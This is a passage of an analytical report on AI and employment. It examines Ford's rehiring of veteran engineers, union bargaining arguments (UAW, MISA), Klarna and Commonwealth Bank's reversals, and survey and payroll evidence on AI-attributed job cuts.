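The protections can be changed or waived. The World Socialist Web Site (2023), which is hostile to the UAW's leadership, quotes another letter under which local managers and union officials may change or waive contract terms for pilot projects, and calls this collusion. Under a similar provision in the main contract, the local union must agree to any waiver, and Ford's labor office and the UAW's national Ford department must both approve it in writing. So Ford cannot suspend the rules by itself, but the union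 could agree to relax them in return for something such as a promise of new work for the plant.

The main contract expires on 30 April 2028. Fain chose the date so that members could strike on May Day, according to Wayne State University's *UAW President Fain 'wholeheartedly' endorses deal with Ford*. The salaried contract ends a day later. Contracts at General Motors and Stellantis, the other two big Detroit carmakers, expire at about the same time. Together with Ford's, they cover 150,000 workers. The UAW plans to make AI a central issue in the talks on new contracts. Fain told delegates in June that "the rainy day is now", but the union will probably have to wait until 2028 for major new AI terms at Ford, unless the company agrees to reopen the contract.

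Ford's hourly workers already get notice and some training, so the demands from Washington would help them most on bargaining. Legal rights to notice and retraining would matter more to people without a union contract, including most of Ford's engineers.

### MISA's argument and Fain's if AI inspection improves

MISA argues that employers should keep experienced people because AI cannot do what they do, an argument that better cameras would weaken. Better cameras would strengthen Fain's argument that workers should benefit when AI makes them more productive.

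Suppose ten inspectors check connectors at a plant and each earns $80,000 a year. The company installs cameras that cost $200,000 a year, and six inspectors can do the remaining work. The company saves $320,000 a year in pay, or $120,000 after paying for the cameras. It could use that money in several ways.

| Arrangement | Inspectors | Hours a week | Yearly pay each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cameras | 10 | 40 | $80,000 |
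| Company keeps the savings | 6 | 40 | $80,000 |
| Remaining inspectors get the savings | 6 | 40 | $100,000 |
| All ten share the work and the savings | 10 | 24 | $60,000 |

If the software improves until four inspectors are enough, MISA's argument supports keeping only four jobs instead of six. The company's yearly savings rise from $120,000 to $280,000, so Fain has more to claim. A union that expects AI to improve would therefore be unwise to rely on MISA's argument alone.

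In the third arrangement, the workers who stay get a 25% raise but four people lose their jobs, so a union could win higher wages and still fail the members whom AI affects most. When all ten share the work, nobody loses a job and hourly pay rises by 25%, but everyone takes home a quarter less. The company could afford to give all ten their old pay for a shorter week only if the cameras also saved it at least $200,000 a year in other ways, such as by preventing expensive recalls.

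Fain's argument is of little use when AI disappoints, as it did at Ford, because there are no gains for the union to share. MISA's argument works better in that case, because the union can point to the failure and ask the company to keep its veterans. A union could use both arguments at the same company for different jobs, with MISA's covering design reviews and Fain's covering the connector checks. But it would struggle to claim that a system cannot do the work while also demanding a share of the savings from it. The union would do better to ask for the test results before choosing an argument.

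Some people in the industry expect inspection to remain hard to automate for a while. Joe Tavares, an executive at a building technology company, told FOX 2 Detroit that final quality checks would be harder to automate than picking up a piece of sheet metal. If so, MISA's argument would hold for longer, though how much longer is unclear.

MISA and Fain also want different things from employers. MISA wants companies to keep human expertise and make sure AI strengthens "the role of workers in shaping the future of work". Ford could claim to have met much of this by adding 350 specialists and letting them correct its AI tools. That would not satisfy Fain, because an operator who works faster with the help of a camera would still earn the same. An employer could satisfy Fain on pay by giving its remaining workers a fair share, even if it let its most experienced people go.

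A union also needs leverage over the employer. Workers who are hard to replace can bargain hard, so MISA's argument for keeping people also describes a source of power. As AI improves, inspectors lose that power just when there is more money to claim. Fain's answer is for other workers to strike on their behalf. Assembly workers could stop a plant even if the inspectors no longer could. At the convention Fain went further and described a "dream" in which UAW members at Ford would strike to win a contract for UAW members at a university.

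## What commentators concluded from the Ford case

Journalists and business writers have said far more than unions about Ford's veteran engineers. Some concluded that AI layoffs are a mistake that employers will have to reverse. Others, including much of the human-resources press, agreed with Ford that AI works when experts train and supervise it. Rosenholtz of Motor1 warned that the workers' victory may not last, because the engineers are improving systems that could replace people.

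Outlets with very different politics welcomed the story. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, ran Wilson's *Iconic American Company Re-Hires Humans After AI Wasn’t Up To Their Jobs*. The Mary Sue, a feminist site about popular culture, gave much the same account in *Ford Is Quietly Rehiring Hundreds of Veteran Engineers After Its AI Experiment*. Their agreement is weak evidence, since nearly all the commentary rests on one press call and Bloomberg's report of it. That report, republished by SupplyChainBrain as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, had already concluded that the engineers' return "cuts against the prevailing wisdom" that AI will replace knowledge workers.

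### AI layoffs as a mistake to undo

Elton Jones of Tom's Guide called the hiring "a bit of cheerful news" and was glad to see companies bring people back for work that AI can't master. Jones and several others also cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company that rebuilt its human customer service after relying heavily on a chatbot. They reason that employers cut staff believing AI can do the work, then have to pay to get the people back when quality falls.

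This argument relies on Ford having rehired people after its automated systems disappointed it. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said "We brought back technical specialists", according to SupplyChainBrain. But neither Galhotra nor Poon is quoted as saying that Ford had dismissed anyone because of AI. The business writer Bernard Marr nevertheless wrote that Ford had admitted to being too optimistic about how quickly AI could let it cut its workforce, although the optimism Poon described was about the quality of Ford's vehicles.

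Brian Solis, who writes about technology and business, made the same assumption in a podcast for Allwork.Space (2026), but he also said that companies cut jobs for a different reason, to help pay for AI. An employer can do that even if AI does none of the work those employees did. Ford similarly cut jobs in 2022 to help fund electric and software-based vehicles. The cuts included 2,000 salaried workers, about 6% of its salaried staff in the United States and Canada, according to Fortune (2022).

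Early in 2023 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, complained, "It takes us 25% more engineers to do the same work", presumably meaning compared with rivals (Bove, 2023, *Ford’s CEO is the new face of a more ‘efficient’ corporate America*). That June, Ford began telling several hundred engineers and other salaried employees that they would lose their jobs (Michigan Public, 2023, *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost*). It started adding technical specialists at about the same time. Ford seems to have thought it had too many engineers overall but too few who could foresee faults.

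The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See* makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on AI. It traces many of Ford's problems to an $11 billion restructuring under Jim Hackett, Farley's predecessor. Hackett had told employees in an email that the 2018 operating margin of 4.4% was about half what it should be. Many of the vehicles Ford later recalled were in development between the late 2010s and early 2020s. An editor's note describes similar trouble at Chrysler, where many experienced people left during bankruptcies and bailouts without writing down enough of what they knew. Chrysler also encouraged staff to change departments every two years, so few became experts in anything.

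This explanation fits Poon's account of veterans leaving before Ford had used their knowledge. The dates are only suggestive, because recalls usually come a few years after a vehicle's launch, so recent recalls would involve designs from that period anyway. Personnel records would be needed to show that the engineers who left were the ones who could have prevented the recalls.

Supporters of job cuts could reply that Ford has reversed very few of them. Not all of the 350 specialists had previously lost jobs at Ford, but even if they had, they would amount to about 7% of the 5,300 salaried jobs Ford has shed since 2020, or 5% of the 7,000 in the Carscoops headline. An executive could conclude that a company can cut thousands of jobs and later hire a few hundred people with the skills it lacks. This approach saved Ford money only if the cut salaries added up to more than the cost of avoidable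 recalls, and Ford has not published those figures.

### AI as a tool that needs experts

Ford itself concluded that it needs both AI and experienced people. A representative told Fortune that AI "in tandem with deep technical expertise, is what's needed", Rogelberg reports. Farley gave AI less credit, saying the improvement came "most of all" from "old-fashioned hard work".

Much of the human-resources press agreed. *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (Sellers, 2026) urged employers to use AI to strengthen human expertise instead of cutting headcount, and cited an analysis of job advertisements by the accounting firm PwC. HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver*, by William Furney, argued that companies may do better by combining AI with staff whose judgment they cannot easily replicate. Solis believed that Ford had replaced people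 with AI, but also concluded, in *Ford Offers a Powerful Lesson and Story About Replacing People with AI*, that companies should redesign work so that people and AI systems collaborate.

Experts supply the examples and corrections from which an AI system learns, and they notice when its answers are wrong. A company that loses its experts therefore gets worse AI tools and is less likely to notice that they are worse. The Mary Sue warns that a company may find out too late that "no one is left who can tell the AI it's wrong". It also quotes Matt Beane, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as saying that "cleanup is always harder than prevention".

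The evidence from Ford is its rise in the J.D. Power ranking and Poon's statement that its tools needed training by the most experienced people. According to a similarly favorable note on a Business Insider article in the OECD's database of AI incidents, there was "no indication of harm or malfunction" and Ford's AI inspection systems were part of a successful strategy. However, the title of the same OECD entry attributes recalls to AI failures.

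Ford has not shown that the specialists improved its AI tools. It could test this by running the old and the retrained software on the same past designs and counting the known faults each version flagged. The ranking can't replace such a test because it also reflects Ford's other changes. The Autopian expects it to take another couple of years to find out whether the specialists fixed the quality problem at all.

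The claim that AI works when experts supervise it is also hard to refute. If a project succeeds, the experts get the credit, and if it fails, someone can say that the experts trained the system badly or joined too late. The Mary Sue even said that Ford's tools were not flawed and that the company had merely lost the people who could guide them. Poon's remarks don't support that distinction, because poor training data makes the tool itself flawed. Ford also has an interest in blaming the loss of experts, since this lets it admit a mistake and keep expanding its use of AI.

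As another reason to keep people, Rogelberg cites Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro, who has said that AI still costs far more than human labor. That reason holds only until AI gets cheaper. The need for expert supervision is a more lasting reason, but it justifies keeping only enough experts to train and check the tools.

### "Train their own replacements"

Rosenholtz wrote that the hiring "may only be a temporary victory" for human workers. Ford confirms that the specialists teach younger employees and reprogram its AI. Rosenholtz took these duties to mean that Ford had brought people back "temporarily to train their own replacements".

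No source supports the word "temporarily". Rosenholtz inferred it from the duties, and no published account gives the length of any specialist's contract. The known facts suggest lasting jobs. Ford promoted some of the specialists from its own staff, and companies don't usually promote people into short-term posts. Poon told the trade paper Automotive News, in remarks quoted by The Autopian, that Ford needed "subject-matter experts in all of our key technology areas". Each specialist concentrates on a particular component, which seems more like a permanent way of organizing engineers than a project to hand work over to software.

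But a permanent job may not last either, because American employers can usually dismiss staff without a union contract at any time, and few of Ford's design engineers have one. Rosenholtz could drop the claim about temporary contracts and still argue that the specialists are making themselves dispensable.

The younger engineers will eventually replace them in any case. For AI to do so, four things would have to happen.

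1. **The specialists pass on what they know to the tools.** Ford says they have begun to do this.
2. **The tools learn to find faults in new designs about as well as the specialists do.** Ford has not published any test of this.
3. **Ford trusts the tools enough to stop holding design reviews.** The reviews are still mandatory.
4. **Ford cuts the specialists' jobs instead of giving them other work.** It has not said what it would do.

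AI could also reduce the number of specialists a company needs without matching the skill of any of them. According to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *This Ford sculptor has carved cars out of clay for 40 years*, AI and virtual reality have halved the time one veteran sculptor in Ford's clay model studio needs for the work. If every sculptor became twice as fast, Ford could make the same number of models with half as many sculptors, or keep them all and try more designs. Design reviews may not speed up as much, because engineers still have to think of what could go wrong.

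Ford has a financial reason to keep the specialists as long as it believes they prevent recalls. At an assumed $200,000 each per year, which is not a Ford figure, all 350 cost $70 million a year. The $570 million charge for a single group of recalled crossovers would pay for them for about eight years. But new managers may not believe the specialists prevent recalls, because the accounts show their salaries but not any recalls they prevent. Another round of cost cutting may therefore be a greater threat to their jobs than the AI they are training.

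### Farley's forecasts about jobs

Critics often contrasted the hiring with a prediction Farley made at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025. According to Ford Authority (2025), he said that AI would replace "literally half" of white-collar workers in the United States. TechSpot notes that he did not elaborate, and the quoted remark includes no date.

Farley was more cautious about factory work. At the same festival, according to Fortune (2025), he described a worker at a German plant who had used a bicycle tire and a wooden slat to close a tailgate that was stuck on the line. Farley's later remarks on jobs appear in *Ford CEO Jim Farley hopes AI will help blue-collar workers* (Paoli, 2025) and *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

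| Date | Work | What Farley said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US white-collar jobs | AI will replace "literally half" of the workers |
| June 2025 | Ford's operations | Robots can do perhaps 10%, or 20% with humanoid robots, but not 80% |
| October 2025 | Blue-collar jobs | Hopes AI will help, but "it's hard to say that today" |
| September 2026 | Skilled trades | Most jobs will use AI and be "protected from it" |
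| September 2026 | Spreadsheet work in finance, call centers, entry-level programming | AI will change and eliminate jobs |

Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings* (2026) opens with Farley's forecast from "last year" and then says that Ford brought back 350 veterans "this year", as if events had proved him wrong. But Ford had already been adding specialists for about two years when he made the forecast in Aspen, and he apparently saw no conflict between the forecast and the hiring.

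Ford's hiring also doesn't contradict Farley's forecast. He was talking about tens of millions of workers across the United States and gave no date. AI could replace half of them while carmakers still competed for engineers who can foresee a failure. Hiring 350 people at one company is therefore almost no evidence against the forecast.

The case gives a reason to doubt forecasts by Ford's managers, who had access to the tools and knew the work but, by Poon's account, still overestimated what AI could do. Farley's claim that AI will wipe out half of white-collar jobs was much broader, and he offered less support for it. *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar* (Ma, 2025) shows that he was also campaigning for more vocational training at the time, since it pairs his forecast with a shortage of skilled tradespeople. A dramatic number about office jobs helps that campaign,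 so "half" is better understood as a warning than as an estimate.

By September 2026 Farley was distinguishing between kinds of office work and naming mostly routine jobs as at risk, at least in what he called the "first inning of AI". This is easier to reconcile with the hiring. The specialists work in offices, but like the trades Farley expects to survive, their work depends on diagnosing failures and judging how physical things behave. More than 10,000 of Ford's factory workers are in such trades, and Lichtenberg reports that they increasingly repair robots and maintain automated equipment.

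Companies that stop hiring entry-level programmers could later run short of experienced ones, just as a carmaker that stops training young engineers could run short of veterans.

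## What the evidence says about AI job cuts and reversals

Commentators who saw Ford's hiring as part of a wider retreat from AI added other examples. Besides Klarna, Tom's Guide cited a survey of human-resources managers, and Boing Boing cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These examples suggest that some employers have trusted AI too much, but they don't show how often that happens, and the MIT study is not about jobs. Payroll data, however, suggest that AI affects employment mainly by leading companies to hire fewer young people.

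### Why reversals are hard to interpret

People who follow AI job cuts in the press will hear about a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Reporters cover a large company that takes staff back after relying too much on AI. They have little to report when a company starts processing its invoices with software and leaves three posts empty, and the company has no reason to tell anyone. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the cases that become public differ from the rest.

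A union can't tell how often replacing staff with AI fails just by counting the companies that later took people back. It also needs to know how many companies tried. Fifty reversals would mean a 50% failure rate if 100 companies had tried, but 1% if 5,000 had.

Reversals can look common even when they are rare if reporters cover them more often than successes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that replace staff with AI, 900 are satisfied and 100 reverse the decision. If reporters cover half of the reversals and 2% of the successes, they will publish 50 stories about reversals and 18 about successes. Nearly three-quarters of the stories will be about reversals, although only a tenth of the companies reversed the decision.

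Some selection bias works the other way, because executives like to announce successes. Customer Experience Dive reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said it had reduced its customer support workforce from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations. That reduction of about 4,000 jobs is more than 11 times the number of specialists Ford added. Employers also have reason to keep quiet about reversals, so the press probably misses some of those too.

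### What Klarna replaced and what it restored

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats. The agents worked for outside suppliers, and Klarna now needed a little over 2,000 of them on average instead of 3,000. Siemiatkowski expected Klarna to pay the suppliers $40 million less that year.

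Klarna had laid off about 800 of its own employees in 2022, and many people later connected those layoffs with the chatbot. Siemiatkowski said the two were "totally separate things". Investors had become more cautious in 2022, and none of the 800 were customer service agents. Siemiatkowski said the chatbot caused no layoffs at Klarna in the short term, but that the company had stopped recruiting and was shrinking as people left. Klarna's figures don't show whether the suppliers dismissed some of their agents or moved them to other clients.

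In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna then began a pilot program for remote customer service workers with flexible hours. Customer Experience Dive reports that one aim was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna still used. A spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from the pilot, Klarna would continue not to replace employees who left.

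Klarna restored some human service but did not rehire 700 people, and it kept the chatbot. *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online guide that is not a strong source, reports that by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and Klarna's headcount had fallen from about 5,500 to under 3,000. Boing Boing reports that Siemiatkowski had ended the hiring freeze by early 2026. If these reports are right, Klarna found that it had cut human service too far, even as AI took over more of the work. Both opponents and supporters of job cuts could cite the company accurately.

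### How a union reversed 45 job cuts at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot that answers phone calls. They were among 90 jobs it planned to cut (Campbell, 2025, *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

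Members of the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, said calls were in fact increasing. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. According to *WIN*, a union notice to members, the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that it had not "adequately" weighed all the relevant business considerations and that "the roles were not redundant". It apologized to the 45 employees, who could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

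The two sides' claims about the calls can both be true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would still be busier. According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. That is a mistake about how much work there would be, and it doesn't show that the bot answered calls badly.

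Even the bank's figure seems too small to justify the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine per person per working day. If the jobs were full-time, each call would have to take about 50 minutes to fill the day. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or it may have had other reasons for the cuts.

In the Finance Sector Union's release *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, national secretary Julia Angrisano accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs". The same release calls the cuts "AI-driven", which is hard to reconcile with her accusation. If AI was only a cover, the reversal is evidence about the bank's honesty, not about the limits of AI. The union did not have to establish the bank's motive to win, because rising call volumes undermined the case for the cuts either way.

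Of the three companies, only Commonwealth Bank announced dismissals and attributed them to AI.

| | Ford | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work given to AI | Some design and quality work | Customer service chats | Customer service calls |
| Jobs the company said AI had replaced | None | The equivalent of 700 agents at outside suppliers | 45 of its own |
| Dismissals it attributed to AI | None | None | 45 announced, then withdrawn |
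| What it restored or added | About 350 specialists, only some of them former employees | Flexible remote agents, at first in a pilot | The option to stay, for all 45 |

The best-documented reversal is also the smallest. It involved 45 jobs at a bank with about 2,400 contact center staff, less than 2% of the total.

### What surveys of employers measured

Surveys can avoid part of the selection problem by asking many employers the same questions, whether or not their decisions made the news. Articles about regret cite two surveys especially often. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, published *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Careerminds, which sells outplacement (help for dismissed workers in finding new jobs), published *AI-led layoffs* (2026). Both companies benefit if employers think they need help with layoffs. A third survey,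 by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025), asked about job cuts themselves.

| Survey | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, February–March 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories, at medium and large organizations | 39% had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI |
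| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 8.4% would repeat their AI-driven restructuring unchanged |

Orgvue's headline figure of 55% covers only leaders who had made people redundant because of AI. Those who admitted wrong decisions were about 21% of everyone surveyed. "Wrong decisions" is also a broad phrase, since a leader who cut 100 jobs and regretted only two of the cuts could agree with it.

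CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) similarly changed the meaning of Careerminds' figure, by counting everyone who would change something as regretting the layoffs. But 50.3% of respondents wanted only selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut, while 41.2% would definitely act differently. On another question, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. An equally accurate headline would be that nearly nine in ten said AI had successfully replaced at least some of the roles.

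The survey's figures on rehiring are more useful to unions. Among companies that had made AI-led layoffs, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the roles and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. Some 32.9% said they had lost critical skills, which resembles what Poon described at Ford. If these figures are typical, partial reversals are common. But Careerminds does not explain how it found its 600 respondents, and a company may refill a role because business has improved rather than because AI failed.

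Two of Careerminds' other claims are weaker than they look. Its heading says 75% of organizations found that layoffs cost more than they saved, but its own figures show that 30.9% lost money and 42.4% broke even. It also treats as significant that only 2.1% of companies waited more than a year to rehire. But it surveyed people who had made layoffs within the past year, so very few of them could have waited that long.

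Forecasts often appear beside these surveys as if they were findings. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. It also thought that broader economic conditions, not just automation, had influenced most of the recent cuts. Forrester, another research firm, expected in *Predictions 2026* that employers would quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs. The two forecasts are less alike than they sound, because Gartner's is about the share of companies that rehire and Forrester's is about the share of layoffs reversed.

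Even if Forrester is right, many dismissed workers won't benefit, because it expects the jobs to return offshore or at lower wages. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* points out that the worker then bears the loss from the employer's mistake. TNW also credits Forrester with finding that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs. Orgvue reports the same number, possibly from the same survey, so a union that cites both may be counting one result twice.

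### The MIT study of AI pilots

Many articles about AI disappointing employers cite the 2025 MIT study, but they differ on what it found. Rogelberg, who calls the study contested, writes that only 5% of companies saw a meaningful return from their generative AI pilots, or trial projects. Boing Boing writes that about 95% of pilots produced no measurable profit. These are different claims, because if every company ran 20 pilots and made money from only one, 95% of pilots would fail even though every company had a success.

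Neither article explains how the researchers chose the companies, what they counted as a return or how long they waited for it, and a reader needs this information to judge the figure. A pilot that lost money in its first few months might pay off after two years, and the figure might not distinguish companies that found no return from those that never measured it.

The figure has a more basic problem as evidence about job cuts, because both versions measure financial results, not how many employers replaced people with AI or took them back. Companies can run a pilot without dismissing anyone, and a pilot that earns nothing may just end. An employer might also use a mediocre chatbot as a reason to leave a post empty, even if the chatbot never makes a profit. Boing Boing's other statistic, that 42% of companies scrapped most of their AI initiatives in 2025, doesn't show how many employers replaced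 or rehired people either.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs in the United States comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced job cuts by the reasons employers give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 28% of these cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). CFi.CN's Chinese summary of the report, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), gives the number of cuts attributed to AI as 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure.

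Announced job cuts attributed to AI totaled 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. But total cuts for all causes fell by 41%, partly because government cuts fell by 92%. That drop in the total would have raised AI's share even if the number of AI cuts had stayed the same.

The count also changes too abruptly to be a good measure of what AI can do. Employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That leaves only about 8,700 for August through October, before nearly 21,000 in November. A few large announcements can cause a jump like this, and companies may take years to make the cuts they announce. Procter & Gamble, for instance, announced in November that it would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce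 by 20% to 30% by 2030.

The firm's Andy Challenger considers it new for consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, to cite AI for job cuts. That would matter to unions outside the technology industry, but these cuts are still only announcements. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. US employers cut 6,000 jobs overall in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4%, and one weak month does not show how much AI contributed.

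### Payroll data on young workers

Payroll records are better evidence because they show whom companies employ, whatever reasons the companies give. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could do or speed up, then compares employment in more and less exposed occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

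They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen since 2022 by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, while rising by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

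Companies reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more, so the trend barely appears in stories about layoffs and reversals. Graduates a company never hired are not in Challenger's count, have no union to represent them in layoffs and cannot be rehired.

The study also bears on MISA's claim about tacit knowledge. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports in a summary that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend more on practice and mentorship. This supports MISA's claim better than Ford's experience does, because the study covers many employers. It suggests that experience has protected workers so far, but can't show that the protection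 will last.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. Their sample also overrepresents large companies and people in exposed occupations. But the gap persists when they leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. AI is probably one of the causes, but nobody can yet reliably estimate its share.

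### Call centers after a decade of growth

Call centers are a useful test because chatbots and voice bots do much the same work as their employees. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put worldwide call center employment at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters it covered since 2009, only the latest eight had lower employment than a year earlier. A two-year decline after such steady growth is unlikely to be chance, though the timing does not prove that AI caused it.

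The Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This does not contradict Revelio Labs, because the Philippine figure includes information technology and other office services, and one country can gain work while the world total falls. AI may even help some countries gain work. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that companies can move work between countries more easily when software handles language better. A worker in a rich country could then lose a job to someone abroad, partly because of AI.

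A 5.3% decline is much smaller than the collapse some people predicted, but it also suggests that employers are not generally undoing their AI cuts. Some companies may be rehiring while a larger number let their call centers shrink. In a worldwide S&P Global survey, the share of companies reporting that AI had eliminated jobs over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had added them. The affected work included manufacturing and customer service.

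### Why employers may overstate or understate AI's role

An executive who cuts jobs because of weak sales can blame AI instead, which hides the weak sales and makes the company look modern and efficient. Forrester calls this "AI-washing". Its analysts also found that senior managers too often dismiss people for "the future promise of AI", ITPro reports. These managers sincerely believe in the AI, but it isn't doing the work yet.

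Other employers have reasons to understate AI's role in job cuts. Citing AI may frighten the remaining staff, anger customers and give a union something specific to challenge. Employers can cite a vaguer reason, such as restructuring, instead. In November 2025, US employers attributed 20,217 cuts to restructuring and 6,280 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Some of those restructurings may have depended on AI, but the category does not show how many.

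Much of AI's possible effect on jobs never becomes a layoff. Klarna bought fewer hours from suppliers and left posts empty, so it could replace much human work and still truthfully deny having dismissed anyone because of AI. Employers' accounts therefore understate AI's effect in some cases and overstate it in others, and there is no good reason to assume that these errors cancel out.

### What a union could fairly claim

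A union disputing job cuts could fairly say that employers sometimes misjudge how much work AI will remove, and that some have had to refill jobs within months. Commonwealth Bank is the best example because it admitted its mistake. The Careerminds survey can also support the point if the union mentions who paid for it. Neither shows that most AI layoffs fail, since nobody has a reliable count of how many employers have made them.

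A union that cites Challenger's 142,393 as proof that AI is destroying jobs is accepting employers' explanations for layoffs. It can't then easily dismiss its own employer's explanation as a cover for cost cutting, unless it has evidence from that workplace. The Finance Sector Union had such evidence, because its members knew how busy the phones were.

MISA could follow the same method if a dealership group wanted to give its booking calls to a voice bot. It could ask how many calls customers made each month, how many the bot completed without help and how many customers called again about the same problem. South African law lets the union request relevant information during a retrenchment. These records would be more persuasive than foreign statistics, which mostly describe the United States and don't cover South African dealerships.

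The payroll data also give unions a reason to bargain over hiring. An agreement that only limits dismissals would protect current employees but let the employer stop hiring beginners. A union could ask the employer to take on a minimum number of trainees each year, or to report how many entry-level posts it has left empty since it introduced AI.
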